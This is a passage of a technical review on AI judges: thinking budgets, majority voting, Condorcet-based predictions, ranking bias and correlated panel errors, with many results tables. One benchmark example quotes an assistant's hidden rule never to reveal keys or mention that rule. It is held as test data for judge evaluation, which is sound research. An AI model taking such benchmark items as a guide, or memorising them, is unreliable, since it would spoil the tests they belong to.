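*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trains models to reason specifically about which of two answers is better, whereas Qwen3.5-4B learned to reason as a general-purpose model. It starts from open models that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, and trains them on about 420,000 pairs of answers in which one is labelled as better. Each label comes from a program that checked the answers, from preference data, or from GPT-4o.

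During training, the judge writes 16 traces for the same pair. A trace that ends by picking the better answer earns a reward of +1, and any other trace earns −1. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then measures each trace against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 12 of the 16 verdicts are right, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct trace has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training then makes the tokens in the correct traces more likely and those in the wrong traces less likely. If all 16 verdicts are right, or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and the judge learns nothing from the pair. The reward doesn't depend on length or style, so training makes a habit such as double-checking more common only if traces that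 contain it end in the right verdict more often.

Accuracy on RewardBench rose with the thinking budget at all three judge sizes tested, 7B, 14B and 32B, and the larger judges were more accurate. To enforce each budget, the researchers cut off any reasoning that reached the limit, then allowed 100 more tokens for the verdict. They chose 100 because the 32B judge had always stated its verdict in fewer, and a generous allowance would have let a judge keep reasoning well past a small budget.

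This shows that cutting the judges' reasoning short makes them less accurate. It is weaker evidence about how much reasoning the task needs, because the judges were trained with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response and had not been trained to reason briefly. In the same paper, the researchers also trained a control called DirectJudge, using the same data and starting models, to give its verdict immediately. It scored 80.2% on RewardBench at 7B and 90.4% at 32B, compared with 82.2% and 91.2% for the judges that reason. Reasoning therefore added 2.0 points at 7B and 0.8 at 32B, with the clearest advantage in the benchmark's reasoning category.

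*RM-R1* (2025) trained versions of a 14B judge with budgets from 512 to 8,192 tokens and tested each under the cap it had trained with, so each had practice working within its limit. Average accuracy over three benchmarks still rose with the budget. But each budget used a differently trained model, so the rise combines the effects of longer reasoning during training and during judging.

In *Reward Reasoning Model*, voting further improved judges that had already written full reasoning traces. The scores below are percentages. PandaLM Test measures agreement with human preferences, and the last row averages three subsets of the Correctness half of PPE.

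| Test | Votes | 7B, one verdict | 7B, vote | 32B, one verdict | 32B, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 16 | 82.2 | 84.8 | 91.2 | 91.9 |
| PandaLM Test | 16 | 72.9 | 75.9 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| PPE Correctness subsets | 5 | 70.3 | 72.4 | 80.7 | 81.7 |

The 7B judge gained more from voting than the 32B judge did on every test. On RewardBench, it gained 2.6 points from 16 votes, slightly more than its advantage over DirectJudge.

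The training also changed what the traces contained. Words that suggest self-checking, such as "wait" and "verify", appeared in 53% of the original model's responses and 63% of those from the 32B judge trained from it. Phrases that introduce a different approach, such as "alternatively", rose from 34% of responses to 41%. The paper also reports that the share of responses comparing answers rose from 85% to 90%, but its keyword list for comparison includes the word "more", so this is weak evidence of a real increase.

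One of its examples is a programming task about powers of three that banned loops and recursion. The original model analysed the two programs in turn, decided that the second used an unsuitable method, and preferred the first. The trained judge tried the code on some examples, went back to the instruction, recalled the ban, and chose the second.

Training seems to matter even more when a judge is forced to continue past the point where it would naturally stop. Chan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *J1: Exploring Simple Test-Time Scaling for LLM-as-a-Judge*, which is unrelated to Meta's J1 judges. They added "wait" whenever the judge tried to finish, a method Muennighoff and colleagues had applied to problem-solving. They first trained their judge, J1-7B, to imitate examples of judging that contained reflection, then trained it with reinforcement learning, using rewards that a program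 could check.

Chan and colleagues found that making existing judges think longer did not reliably improve their accuracy. After the first stage of J1-7B's training, which used imitation, its accuracy still rose only weakly with extra thinking. A strong upward trend appeared mainly during reinforcement learning. This is probably because imitation teaches a judge to write sentences that sound like reflection whether or not they change anything, while reinforcement learning favours the ones that lead to a correct verdict.

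The second stage also raised the judge's average accuracy over four test sets, from 67.6% after imitation to 76.0% after reinforcement learning, according to the *J1-7B-RL* model card. Most of the gain came from code preferences, where accuracy rose from 49.2%, no better than guessing, to 67.8%, and from mathematics, where it rose from 82.4% to 90.2%. Accuracy on RewardBench changed by only 1.9 points. These results don't measure how quickly accuracy rose with longer reasoning, but they suggest that the judge learned to use reasoning best where it could check an answer.

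This effect may not require a large reinforcement-learning run. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) trained a verifier to check solutions step by step, using only 1,000 synthetic examples. When forced to think for longer, the verifier made better use of the extra tokens than an untrained judge did.

Training a model to reason more briefly can also reduce its accuracy. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes a 4B decision model that wrote about 2,100 tokens per trace on a test of decisions requiring computation, with an accuracy of 60.4%. Further training that penalised traces over 512 tokens roughly halved trace length, but accuracy fell to 52.9%. The developers chose a budget of 3,072 tokens for the released models.

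### What separates rising, flat and falling curves

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, found that higher reasoning effort raised one AI judge's agreement with human experts but not another's. The judges scored candidate proofs of Olympiad problems after reading the problem and a reference solution. A judge agreed with an expert if both their scores put the proof on the same side of a pass mark. The open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts on 72% of proofs at its minimal effort setting and 84% at its highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 84.0% at both its default and high settings, although its reasoning grew from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens per proof and the cost of judging 200 proofs rose from $7.07 to $28.61.

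The two results come from different samples of 200 proofs. Grayzel varied GPT-OSS-120B's effort on an exploratory sample, also used to select the study's cheaper judges, and Gemini's on a separate validation sample. Each comparison is sound within its own sample, but the matching scores of 84% don't show that the two judges are equally good. Experts failed most of the proofs, so a judge that failed every one would score 71.5% on the validation sample and, based on the paper's counts of passing proofs, 68.5% on the exploratory one. At minimal effort, GPT-OSS-120B scored hardly better than that 68.5%.

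Its 12-point gain is too large to attribute to chance. Grayzel ran the judge four times at the highest effort on the validation sample, and its agreement ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%, so its score stayed high on new proofs. Gemini scored the same at both settings, but ten of its 200 verdicts changed, five for the better and five for the worse. The paired formula from earlier gives a difference of zero, plus or minus 3.1 points, so a small gain is still possible.

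Grayzel concludes that the value of reasoning effort depends on the model, but it may depend just as much on where the comparison starts. GPT-OSS-120B started from minimal reasoning, while Gemini was already writing about 2,400 tokens at the lower setting. Gemini might show a steep gain between 0 and 2,400 tokens, but the study has no setting in that range. Li and Wagle would have missed most of the rise in their curve if they had tested only caps above 2,000 tokens.

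A judge may also have less to work out because the prompt already contains some of the information it needs. All of Grayzel's judges had a reference solution, so they did not need to solve the problem themselves. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests the same idea more directly.

In this 2026 paper, judges looked for omissions in clinical notes written by AI. When the prompt contained only a plain criterion for completeness, letting the judge reason raised its score by 0.101 (95% interval 0.048 to 0.153). With the best prompt the researchers wrote by hand, reasoning raised the score by 0.013 (95% interval −0.047 to 0.071). Careful instructions seem to fix some of the same mistakes as longer reasoning, much as the safety rubric did for Jayarao and colleagues.

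Some accuracy curves are flat because the reasoning trace grew much less than the token budget. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to keep its thinking within a given number of tokens while it solved grade-school mathematics problems. The model used 433 tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. The budget quadrupled but the trace grew by only 70%, and accuracy stayed flat. A judge whose trace length responds this weakly to the budget would produce a flat curve even on a task where longer thinking helps.

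It is less common for accuracy to fall with longer reasoning, and the clearest examples come from tasks that need very little reasoning. *SLMJury* compared 10-token verdicts with verdicts of up to 8,192 tokens for 13 small judges, all of which had the reference answer. On mathematics, 8 of the 13 were more accurate with the short verdict. For short verdicts, judges were told to look only at the final answer, and the labels also depended only on the final answer, so the task was close to checking whether two numbers matched. A judge that reasoned for longer could object to a faulty step in a solution whose answer was right, which would have counted as an error. The two settings used different prompts, so length may not be the only cause. On general tasks such as commonsense questions, 8 of the 13 judges were more accurate with reasoning, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on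 a test of which noun a pronoun refers to.

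## How much does a majority vote over repeated verdicts add?

Running the same judge several times and taking its most common verdict usually adds 0 to 4 percentage points of accuracy, with most of the gain coming from the first three to five votes. Averaging the scores of a pointwise judge can add more, partly because it breaks ties. For judges that are right 60 or 70% of the time, these gains are far smaller than one would expect from elementary probability.

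### Taking the vote

To hold a vote, an experimenter sets the temperature above zero and runs the judge k times on the same item. Whitehouse and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for their Llama-based judges. They also sampled each token only from the most likely tokens that together cover 95% of the probability, which excludes rare and often nonsensical continuations.

With a pairwise judge, the experimenter swaps the order of the answers in half of the runs and records each verdict as a vote for an answer, since "A" in one order and "B" in the other refer to the same answer. Swapping matters because the order can affect the verdict. The 8B judge from Whitehouse and colleagues reversed its verdict on 36.8% of the pairs in the Correctness half of PPE when the answers were swapped.

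In a majority vote, the answer with more votes wins, and a coin toss can settle ties. Liu (2026) points out in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that, with this rule, an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it. For example, adding a fourth vote to three doesn't improve accuracy unless a fifth is added too.

### What independent votes would achieve

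Suppose that a judge chooses between two verdicts, that each run is right with probability p, and that the runs are independent. For an odd k, the majority is right with probability

vote@k = Σⱼ C(k, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, with j running from (k + 1)/2 to k

If each verdict has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority of nine verdicts is right about 90% of the time. With three verdicts the figure is 78.4%, with five 83.7% and with seven 87.4%. Even in this ideal case the gains shrink, since going from one verdict to three adds 8.4 points and going from seven to nine adds only 2.7.

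This result is known as Condorcet's jury theorem. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to committees of AI judges but calls the independence of their verdicts an idealization. If p is above 0.5, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the committee grows. If p is below 0.5, it approaches 0%, and a majority vote over nine verdicts from a judge with p = 0.3 would be right only 10% of the time.

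### Meta's J1 judges

Whitehouse and colleagues compared one greedy verdict with the majority vote of 32 sampled verdicts on PPE. The table gives accuracy in percent. The overall figure averages the human-preference and Correctness halves, and the last five rows are the question sets that make up the Correctness half.

| Test | 8B, greedy | 8B, vote@32 | Gain | 70B, greedy | 70B, vote@32 | Gain |
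|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE overall | 59.8 | 61.3 | 1.5 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 0.8 |
| Human preference | 60.3 | 60.6 | 0.3 | 66.3 | 67.0 | 0.7 |
| Correctness | 59.2 | 61.9 | 2.7 | 72.9 | 73.7 | 0.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 70.0 | 76.6 | 6.6 | 86.0 | 88.1 | 2.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.2 | 55.7 | 2.5 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 65.6 | 67.5 | 1.9 | 79.0 | 79.9 | 0.9 |
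| MBPP-Plus (short programs) | 53.1 | 54.6 | 1.5 | 66.0 | 66.5 | 0.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 54.0 | 54.9 | 0.9 | 67.3 | 67.2 | −0.1 |

The 8B judge gained most on mathematics, probably because calculation errors appear in some runs but not others. It gained only 0.3 points on human preference, a net improvement of about 31 verdicts across roughly 10,200 pairs. Chance could easily produce a gain that small, and it took 32 times as many runs of the judge. The 70B judge gained less than the 8B judge on every set of questions with checkable answers.

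Greedy decoding is not the ideal baseline for a vote, but the choice seems to have made little difference here. On the Correctness half, the 70B judge scored 72.9% with greedy decoding and averaged 72.8% over eight sampled runs, although those runs used a temperature of 0.6 and the vote used a temperature of 1. PPE also presented each pair in a single random order, so these votes could not cancel position bias.

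### Fewer ties and fewer reversals

Repeated runs also make a judge more decisive. Whitehouse and colleagues had some of their judges write numerical scores, averaged the scores over N runs, and measured position-consistent accuracy, which is how often the better answer scored higher in both orders. It rose with N for both pairwise and pointwise judges, at both 8B and 70B. As N grew, pairwise judges also reversed their verdicts less often when the answers were swapped, and pointwise judges gave fewer pairs of answers the same score.

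Both effects come from averaging out noise. If a pairwise judge slightly prefers the better answer, one unlucky run in one of the two orders is enough to produce a reversal, and averaging many runs makes this less likely. Order can't affect a pointwise judge, but such a judge may easily give two good answers the same score, such as 8 out of 10, and averaging more runs can separate them.

The pointwise judges therefore had much more to gain. Averaging 32 scores raised the 70B version from 57.8% to 70.0% on PPE, close to the 70.4% its pairwise counterpart reached by voting. On the Correctness half, it scored 74.8%, compared with 73.7% for the pairwise judge. The 8B version scored 54.5% with greedy decoding, 55.8% with a single sampled score and 60.4% with averaging, so sampling added 1.3 points and averaging another 4.6.

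In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured both ties and accuracy. They trained a 32B pointwise judge to score answers from 0 to 10, then used either a single score per answer or the average of two or eight. RM-Bench, the first test in the table, checks whether a judge notices subtle errors and resists the influence of style. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Accuracy, 1 score | 2 scores | 8 scores | Ties, 1 score | 2 scores | 8 scores |
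|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 79.6 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 0.28 |
| JudgeBench | 74.6 | 75.1 | 77.7 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| RewardBench | 87.3 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| PPE Preference | 64.3 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 11.3 | 3.2 | 0.89 |
| PPE Correctness | 70.0 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 10.4 | 2.6 | 0.73 |

Song and colleagues call the high tie rate a key reason why averaging works, but averaging must also have corrected some pairs in which the worse answer had outscored the better one. Their study gave ties half credit, so breaking a tie gains or loses half a point. On RM-Bench, going from one score to eight reduced ties by 4.8 percentage points, which could raise accuracy by at most 2.4 points, but accuracy rose by 5.2. The gains on RewardBench and PPE Correctness were also larger than breaking ties could explain.

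This judge's gains from additional scores level off at different points on different tests. On RM-Bench, the second score added 4.4 of the 5.2 points gained, while on JudgeBench most of the gain came from later scores. *CE-RM* (2026) averaged either two or four scores from another pointwise judge and found the clearest improvement on RM-Bench, PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, where its scoring did not treat ties specially.

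### Checking the work of AI agents

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent vote curves. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each with an AI agent's output, a single requirement, and a human label showing whether the agent met it. The outputs are research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens, and full records of coding sessions, averaging 49,400 tokens.

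In one example, an assistant has a hidden instruction never to reveal passwords or keys and never to mention the rule. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses but cites the rule as its reason. A judge marked the requirement not to quote or paraphrase hidden instructions as met because the assistant had kept the key secret, but the human annotators marked it as failed.

Peng and colleagues tested voting on a fixed 20% of the items, running each of six judges nine times per item at temperature 1. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy over met and failed requirements, averaged across four categories of requirement in each domain. The table shows the change in points compared with a single sampled verdict.

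| Judge | Research, 3 votes | 5 | 7 | 9 | Coding, 3 votes | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
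| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 1.57 | 1.85 | 1.80 | 1.57 |

Voting raised accuracy about three times as much in coding as in research. Peng and colleagues attribute this to less stable verdicts on coding sessions, but the judges also had more errors to correct in coding. On the full benchmark, the six judges average about 91% accuracy on research and 79% on coding. Five votes therefore removed roughly 6% of the errors in research and 9% in coding, a much smaller difference.

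Both average curves are nearly flat after five votes, and Peng and colleagues recommend starting with three to five. The exception is GPT-OSS-120B, whose coding score fell below the single-verdict level. On about a fifth of the requirements, it was wrong in most of its nine runs, so adding votes reinforced the error.

The coding figures for individual judges are imprecise. Agents met most of the coding requirements, so if the 20% sample has the same balance as the full benchmark, it contains only about 29 failed requirements, or roughly seven per category. Changing the verdict on one of those seven moves the overall score by about 1.8 points, so a gain of 2 or 3 points may depend on one or two items. All six judges improved with three votes, which is more persuasive than any single judge's gain, although they all judged the same items.

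### Where other curves flatten

Three votes were also enough in *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), where a judge decides whether a speech transcript means the same as a reference. The correlation with human scores rose from 0.8543 for one verdict to 0.8628 for a majority of three. Five votes did better than three on one dataset but worse overall, and seven brought no further improvement. The instruction-following judges in *IF-RewardBench* also stopped improving by three or five votes.

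A majority vote sometimes adds little or nothing. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on decisions about legal documents, a task close to judging. When the models answered the same request repeatedly, a majority of three changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 points on 30 decisions. Combining answers given under three different conditions raised accuracy on those 30 by 0.19 to 1.11 points, but on the other 93 decisions it lowered the accuracy of Jev, the commercial decision model, by 1.02 points. Five votes led to the same practical conclusion.

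A judge's accuracy can also fall as the number of votes increases. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which GPT-4-Turbo judged questions with two possible answers after reading an adviser's argument for one of them. Its accuracy declined slightly with more votes.

A vote over a few runs can still be worthwhile. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary-checking experiment, the majority of three runs scored higher than the best of those runs for two of the three judges, so voting did more than protect against an unlucky run. *The Coin Flip Judge?* recommends at least 10 to 20 runs when confidence in a verdict matters, and perhaps 50 for borderline questions in important comparisons. That advice is meant to make verdicts stable, though, and the accuracy curves mostly stop rising well before that many runs.

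### The missing gains

The next table compares several of these results, and one for the 7B judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, with the accuracy that Condorcet's formula predicts. The predictions use each judge's single-verdict accuracy as p and treat 32 votes as 31 because of the rule for ties.

| Judge and test | Votes | One verdict (%) | Predicted vote (%) | Measured vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
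| J1 8B, PPE overall | 32 | 59.8 | 87 | 61.3 |
| J1 70B, PPE overall | 32 | 69.6 | 99 | 70.4 |
| J1 8B, MATH | 32 | 70.0 | 99 | 76.6 |
| J1 8B, GPQA | 32 | 53.2 | 64 | 55.7 |
| J1 8B, human preference | 32 | 60.3 | 88 | 60.6 |
| Reward Reasoning Model 7B, PPE Correctness subsets | 5 | 70.3 | 84 | 72.4 |

The formula overestimates every gain and gets their order wrong. It predicts that the 8B judge will gain about 28 points on human preference but only 11 on GPQA, where its single verdicts are closer to guessing and voting should therefore help less. The measured gains were 0.3 points on human preference and 2.5 on GPQA.

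A majority vote rarely overturns a single verdict, which limits how much it can add. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues found that individual runs agreed with the majority of a judge's runs 91.9% of the time for GLM-5 and 98.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even if every overturned verdict had been wrong, voting over those runs could have added only 8.1 percentage points of accuracy for GLM-5 and 1.1 for Gemini.

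The predictions also assume that each judge is equally accurate on every item, an assumption that gave the wrong answer in the earlier two-item example. Liu describes the opposite extreme, a judge that is always right on some items and always wrong on the rest, so that adding votes never changes its accuracy. The J1 results on human preference are much closer to that extreme than to the 88% in the table.

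## Why do more votes stop helping?

Extra votes make a judge's usual verdict on an item more likely to win, whether that verdict is right or wrong. They correct occasional errors on items the judge usually gets right, but also remove occasional correct verdicts on items it usually gets wrong. Accuracy stops changing once the usual verdict wins on nearly every item. Adding different judges to the vote has limited benefit because current models tend to make the same mistakes.

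### Where the curve ends

Item-level accuracy, written q here, is the probability that one sampled verdict on a particular item is correct. By Condorcet's theorem, a large enough vote is almost certain to be right on an item where q is above 0.5 and wrong where it is below. As the number of votes grows, accuracy over a whole test therefore approaches

limit = (share of items with q above 0.5) + ½ × (share of items with q exactly 0.5)

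The second term covers items on which the vote has a 50% chance of being right, however many votes are added. The table applies the formula to an invented judge and four kinds of items.

| Share of items | One verdict (q) | 3 votes | 9 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.95 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.733 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.267 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0 |
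| All items | 0.690 | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

A single verdict from this judge is right 69% of the time, and a majority vote over unlimited verdicts is right 70% of the time. Voting gains 3 points on the items the judge gets right with probability 0.95 and 4 on those at 0.6, but loses 4 on those at 0.4 and 2 on those at 0.1. Condorcet's formula, applied to the average of 0.69, would predict about 99% accuracy from 31 votes. Voting can remove only the errors on items the judge usually gets right, which account for 7 of the 31 points of error in single verdicts.

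The small gain that Meta's 70B J1 judge made on PPE looks similar, though many other mixes of items would also fit it.

Two more votes can change the result only when the existing votes are split as evenly as possible. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* gives the resulting change in accuracy on one item when an odd number of votes k grows to k + 2:

change = C(k, (k + 1)/2) · [q(1 − q)]^((k + 1)/2) · (2q − 1)

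The last factor is positive when q is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. The middle factor shrinks quickly when q is far from 0.5, so accuracy on those items levels off after a few votes, while accuracy on items with q near 0.5 keeps changing. When q is 0.95, going from one vote to three adds 4.3 points, and going from three to five adds 0.6. When q is 0.6, the same steps add 4.8 and 3.5 points.

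A curve that looks flat may therefore still be far from its limit. With enough votes, the accuracy of a judge that is right 51% of the time on every item would approach 100%, and that of a judge that is right 49% of the time would approach 0%. After 101 votes, they would still be at about 58% and 42%. Storing more verdicts per item lets an experimenter estimate more of the curve. But the same paper proves that, without further assumptions, n verdicts per item are not enough to determine the accuracy of votes with more than n verdicts, however many items the test has.

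### When more votes lower accuracy

If a single vote has a slightly less than 0.5 chance of being correct on many items, overall accuracy can rise at first and then fall as votes are added. The paper's example is a judge whose single votes have a 0.9 chance of being correct on 70% of items and a 0.4 chance on the other 30%.

| Votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 31 | 101 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
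| Accuracy (%) | 75.0 | 78.6 | 78.9 | 78.5 | 77.9 | about 74 | about 71 | 70.0 |

The first few votes correct nearly all the mistakes on the easier items. Further votes barely improve accuracy on those items, while accuracy on the harder ones keeps falling. An experimenter who stopped at five votes would report a gain of 3.9 points and might expect more votes to increase it.

This pattern first drew attention in experiments on answering questions. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, had GPT-3.5 answer multiple-choice questions repeatedly and found that accuracy could rise and then fall. In one test, which was close to judging, the model chose from four verdicts on whether evidence supported each of 500 claims. Accuracy peaked and then declined as the number of votes grew from 2 to 1,000.

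They also derived the best number of votes for a simple case with two possible verdicts. Suppose a share α of items has accuracy p₁, above 0.5, and the rest have accuracy p₂, below 0.5. When accuracy rises and then falls, the peak is near

k* = 2 · log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For the judge in the table, this gives 4.6, and the nearest odd number is 5. A real test has many kinds of items, so a developer would first have to estimate the mix from labelled examples.

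With more than two possible verdicts, the right one can win with less than half the votes, but only if it gets more votes than any single wrong one. On one claim in the fact-checking test, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one wrong verdict 56% of the time, so with enough votes the wrong verdict was almost certain to win.

Voting also made GPT-OSS-120B worse at checking coding sessions. Peng and colleagues used nine runs to identify the requirements that the model usually got wrong, which were 19.8% of the total. On these requirements, its single verdicts were right 10.5% of the time, while the majority vote of the same nine runs was wrong every time by definition. Losing those occasional correct verdicts would lower ordinary accuracy by about 2 points. The balanced score fell by 3.6 points, probably because that score gives extra weight to the small number of failed requirements.

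### Bias and variance in rankings

A similar limit applies to ranking error when a judge scores several solutions to a problem and keeps the best. This error, p, is the probability that an incorrect solution scores at least as high as a correct one. Buvanesh and colleagues split it into squared bias and variance.

To derive the split for one pair of solutions, let Z be 1 if the judge misranks the pair and 0 otherwise, so that the average of Z over many repetitions is p. Because Z is always 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, so the average of Z² is also p. For any random quantity, the average of its square equals its variance plus its squared average. Here the squared average, p², is the squared bias, because the ideal value is zero, and the remaining p(1 − p) is the variance. Averaging both terms over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution gives the bias and variance of the whole ranking.

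This kind of bias, unlike bias in the everyday sense, can fall as a judge scores the same solutions more often. Suppose a correct solution gets an average score of 7 and an incorrect one 6, and individual scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. With one score each, the judge misranks the pair 36% of the time, and the squared bias is 0.13. With 16 scores each, the averages vary much less, so the judge misranks the pair only 8% of the time, and the squared bias is below 0.01. If the incorrect solution had the higher average, the misranking rate would instead rise from 64% to 92%, and the squared bias from 0.41 to 0.85.

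Total bias falls at first if enough pairs are of the first kind. With an unlimited number of scores, every p becomes 0 or 1, except in exact ties. The variance disappears, and the squared bias equals the share of pairs in which the incorrect solution has the higher average score. This is the same limit as for voting, but applied to pairs of solutions instead of items.

Buvanesh and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, programming problems and puzzles. Each model wrote 128 solutions per problem and then judged its own work. As the models scored more, variance generally fell, while squared bias usually fell at first and then levelled off. In the most detailed measurements, doubling the number of scoring rounds from 10 to 20 cut variance by 19–28% but changed squared bias by at most 8%. Bias made up 66–87% of the error after 20 rounds. The researchers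 extrapolated the variance curve and estimated that bias would eventually make up 91–99%.

Much of that last figure follows from the definition. Variance tends to zero for any judge with no exact ties, so bias eventually accounts for almost all of any remaining error, even if the judge is excellent. The level where the error plateaus is more informative. The variance fell slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of rounds. Pairs with clearly different average scores would settle much faster, so the judges probably gave many correct and incorrect solutions nearly the same average.

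A perfect judge would solve every problem for which at least one of the N solutions is correct, a score called pass@N. Because of the remaining error, the best scoring method levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128 across the six combinations of model and test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, had the same problem when it judged its own eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. The accuracy of its selections levelled off about 9 points below pass@8. It compared summaries rather than the full attempts, so some of this gap may come from details that the summaries left out.

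### Scoring solutions in groups

As a remedy, Buvanesh and colleagues propose SCORPIO, which changes what the judge sees in each run. It shuffles the solutions, divides them into groups of four, and has the judge score each group together. Further rounds use new random groups, and each solution's final score is its average over all rounds. One round over 128 solutions takes 32 runs of the judge, compared with 128 runs to score them one at a time.

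Grouping helped a lot on the problem about three positive numbers, where gpt-oss-20b had nearly always given a wrong solution full marks. In random groups of four, it gave the same solution a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 runs. In one group, three solutions gave the answer 576 and one gave 1/576. Comparing them led the judge to check whether the numbers had to be greater than 1, the assumption behind the mistake. Taking the most common answer would not have helped, because 67 of the 128 solutions made this mistake and only 45 were right.

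Scoring solutions in groups rather than separately lowered both parts of the ranking error, bias and variance. Bias fell because comparing solutions helped the judge detect mistakes, and variance fell because the cheaper rounds allowed more scores per solution for the same money. On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's peak accuracy was 2–7 points higher than the strongest alternative's, but on code all the methods had similar peaks. Groups of eight also had more bias on code than smaller groups, perhaps because the judge had too much to compare at once.

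One alternative was a tournament, which repeatedly pairs solutions with similar scores. Its variance fell more slowly than SCORPIO's, probably because close comparisons are harder, but the tournament had less bias on code. SCORPIO's bias still levelled off, leaving the gaps of 14.3 and 9 points.

### Do different judges make different mistakes?

Voting doesn't remove shared errors, which are mistakes that recur across samples or judges. One judge run many times repeats its own systematic errors. A panel of different models could avoid this if each model made such errors on different items.

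*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Three tests asked the models to judge short texts, such as whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. These tests don't involve evaluating a model's output, but each item has labels from 100 people. A fourth used pairs of answers from RewardBench.

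Kohli also simulated how the panel would do if its judges erred independently. The simulation used each judge's actual error rates, estimated separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement among people on the three tests with human labels. Accuracies in the table are percentages.

| Test | Best single judge | Panel majority | Predicted if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
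| MNLI (implication) | 71.8 | 72.0 | 94.0 | 2.18 |
| SNLI (implication) | 84.2 | 77.7 | 91.7 | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI (likelier explanation) | 91.2 | 88.7 | 96.3 | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 95.5 | 92.7 | 99.5 | 1.99 |

The panel beat its best member on only one test, by 0.2 points. A panel can still be a reasonable choice for a developer who has no labelled items and so can't tell which member is best. But this panel was far less accurate than nine independent judges would be.

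On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.98% under independence, so unanimous agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

The last column of the table is the effective sample size, the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. Suppose n judges have the same error rate ε and each pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ. The correlation is 0 if one judge's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always fail on the same items. The variance of the panel's average error is then

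ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For m independent judges, it would be ε(1 − ε)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The same formula works for repeated runs of one judge. The correlation between two runs is the variance of q across items divided by m(1 − m), where m is now the judge's average accuracy. For the invented judge whose accuracy rose from 69% to 70%, the correlation is 0.56, so nine runs count as only 1.6 independent votes.

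The effective number of votes doesn't determine how accurate a majority will be. Nine runs of the judge whose accuracy rose and then fell count as 2.8 effective votes, yet its accuracy eventually drops from 75% to 70%. Repeated runs of a judge that never changes its verdicts count as only one vote, but they don't lower its accuracy.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) give the same warning in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and their results illustrate it. They compared panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench 2 and 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences. Accuracies are percentages, and a tied vote counts as an error.

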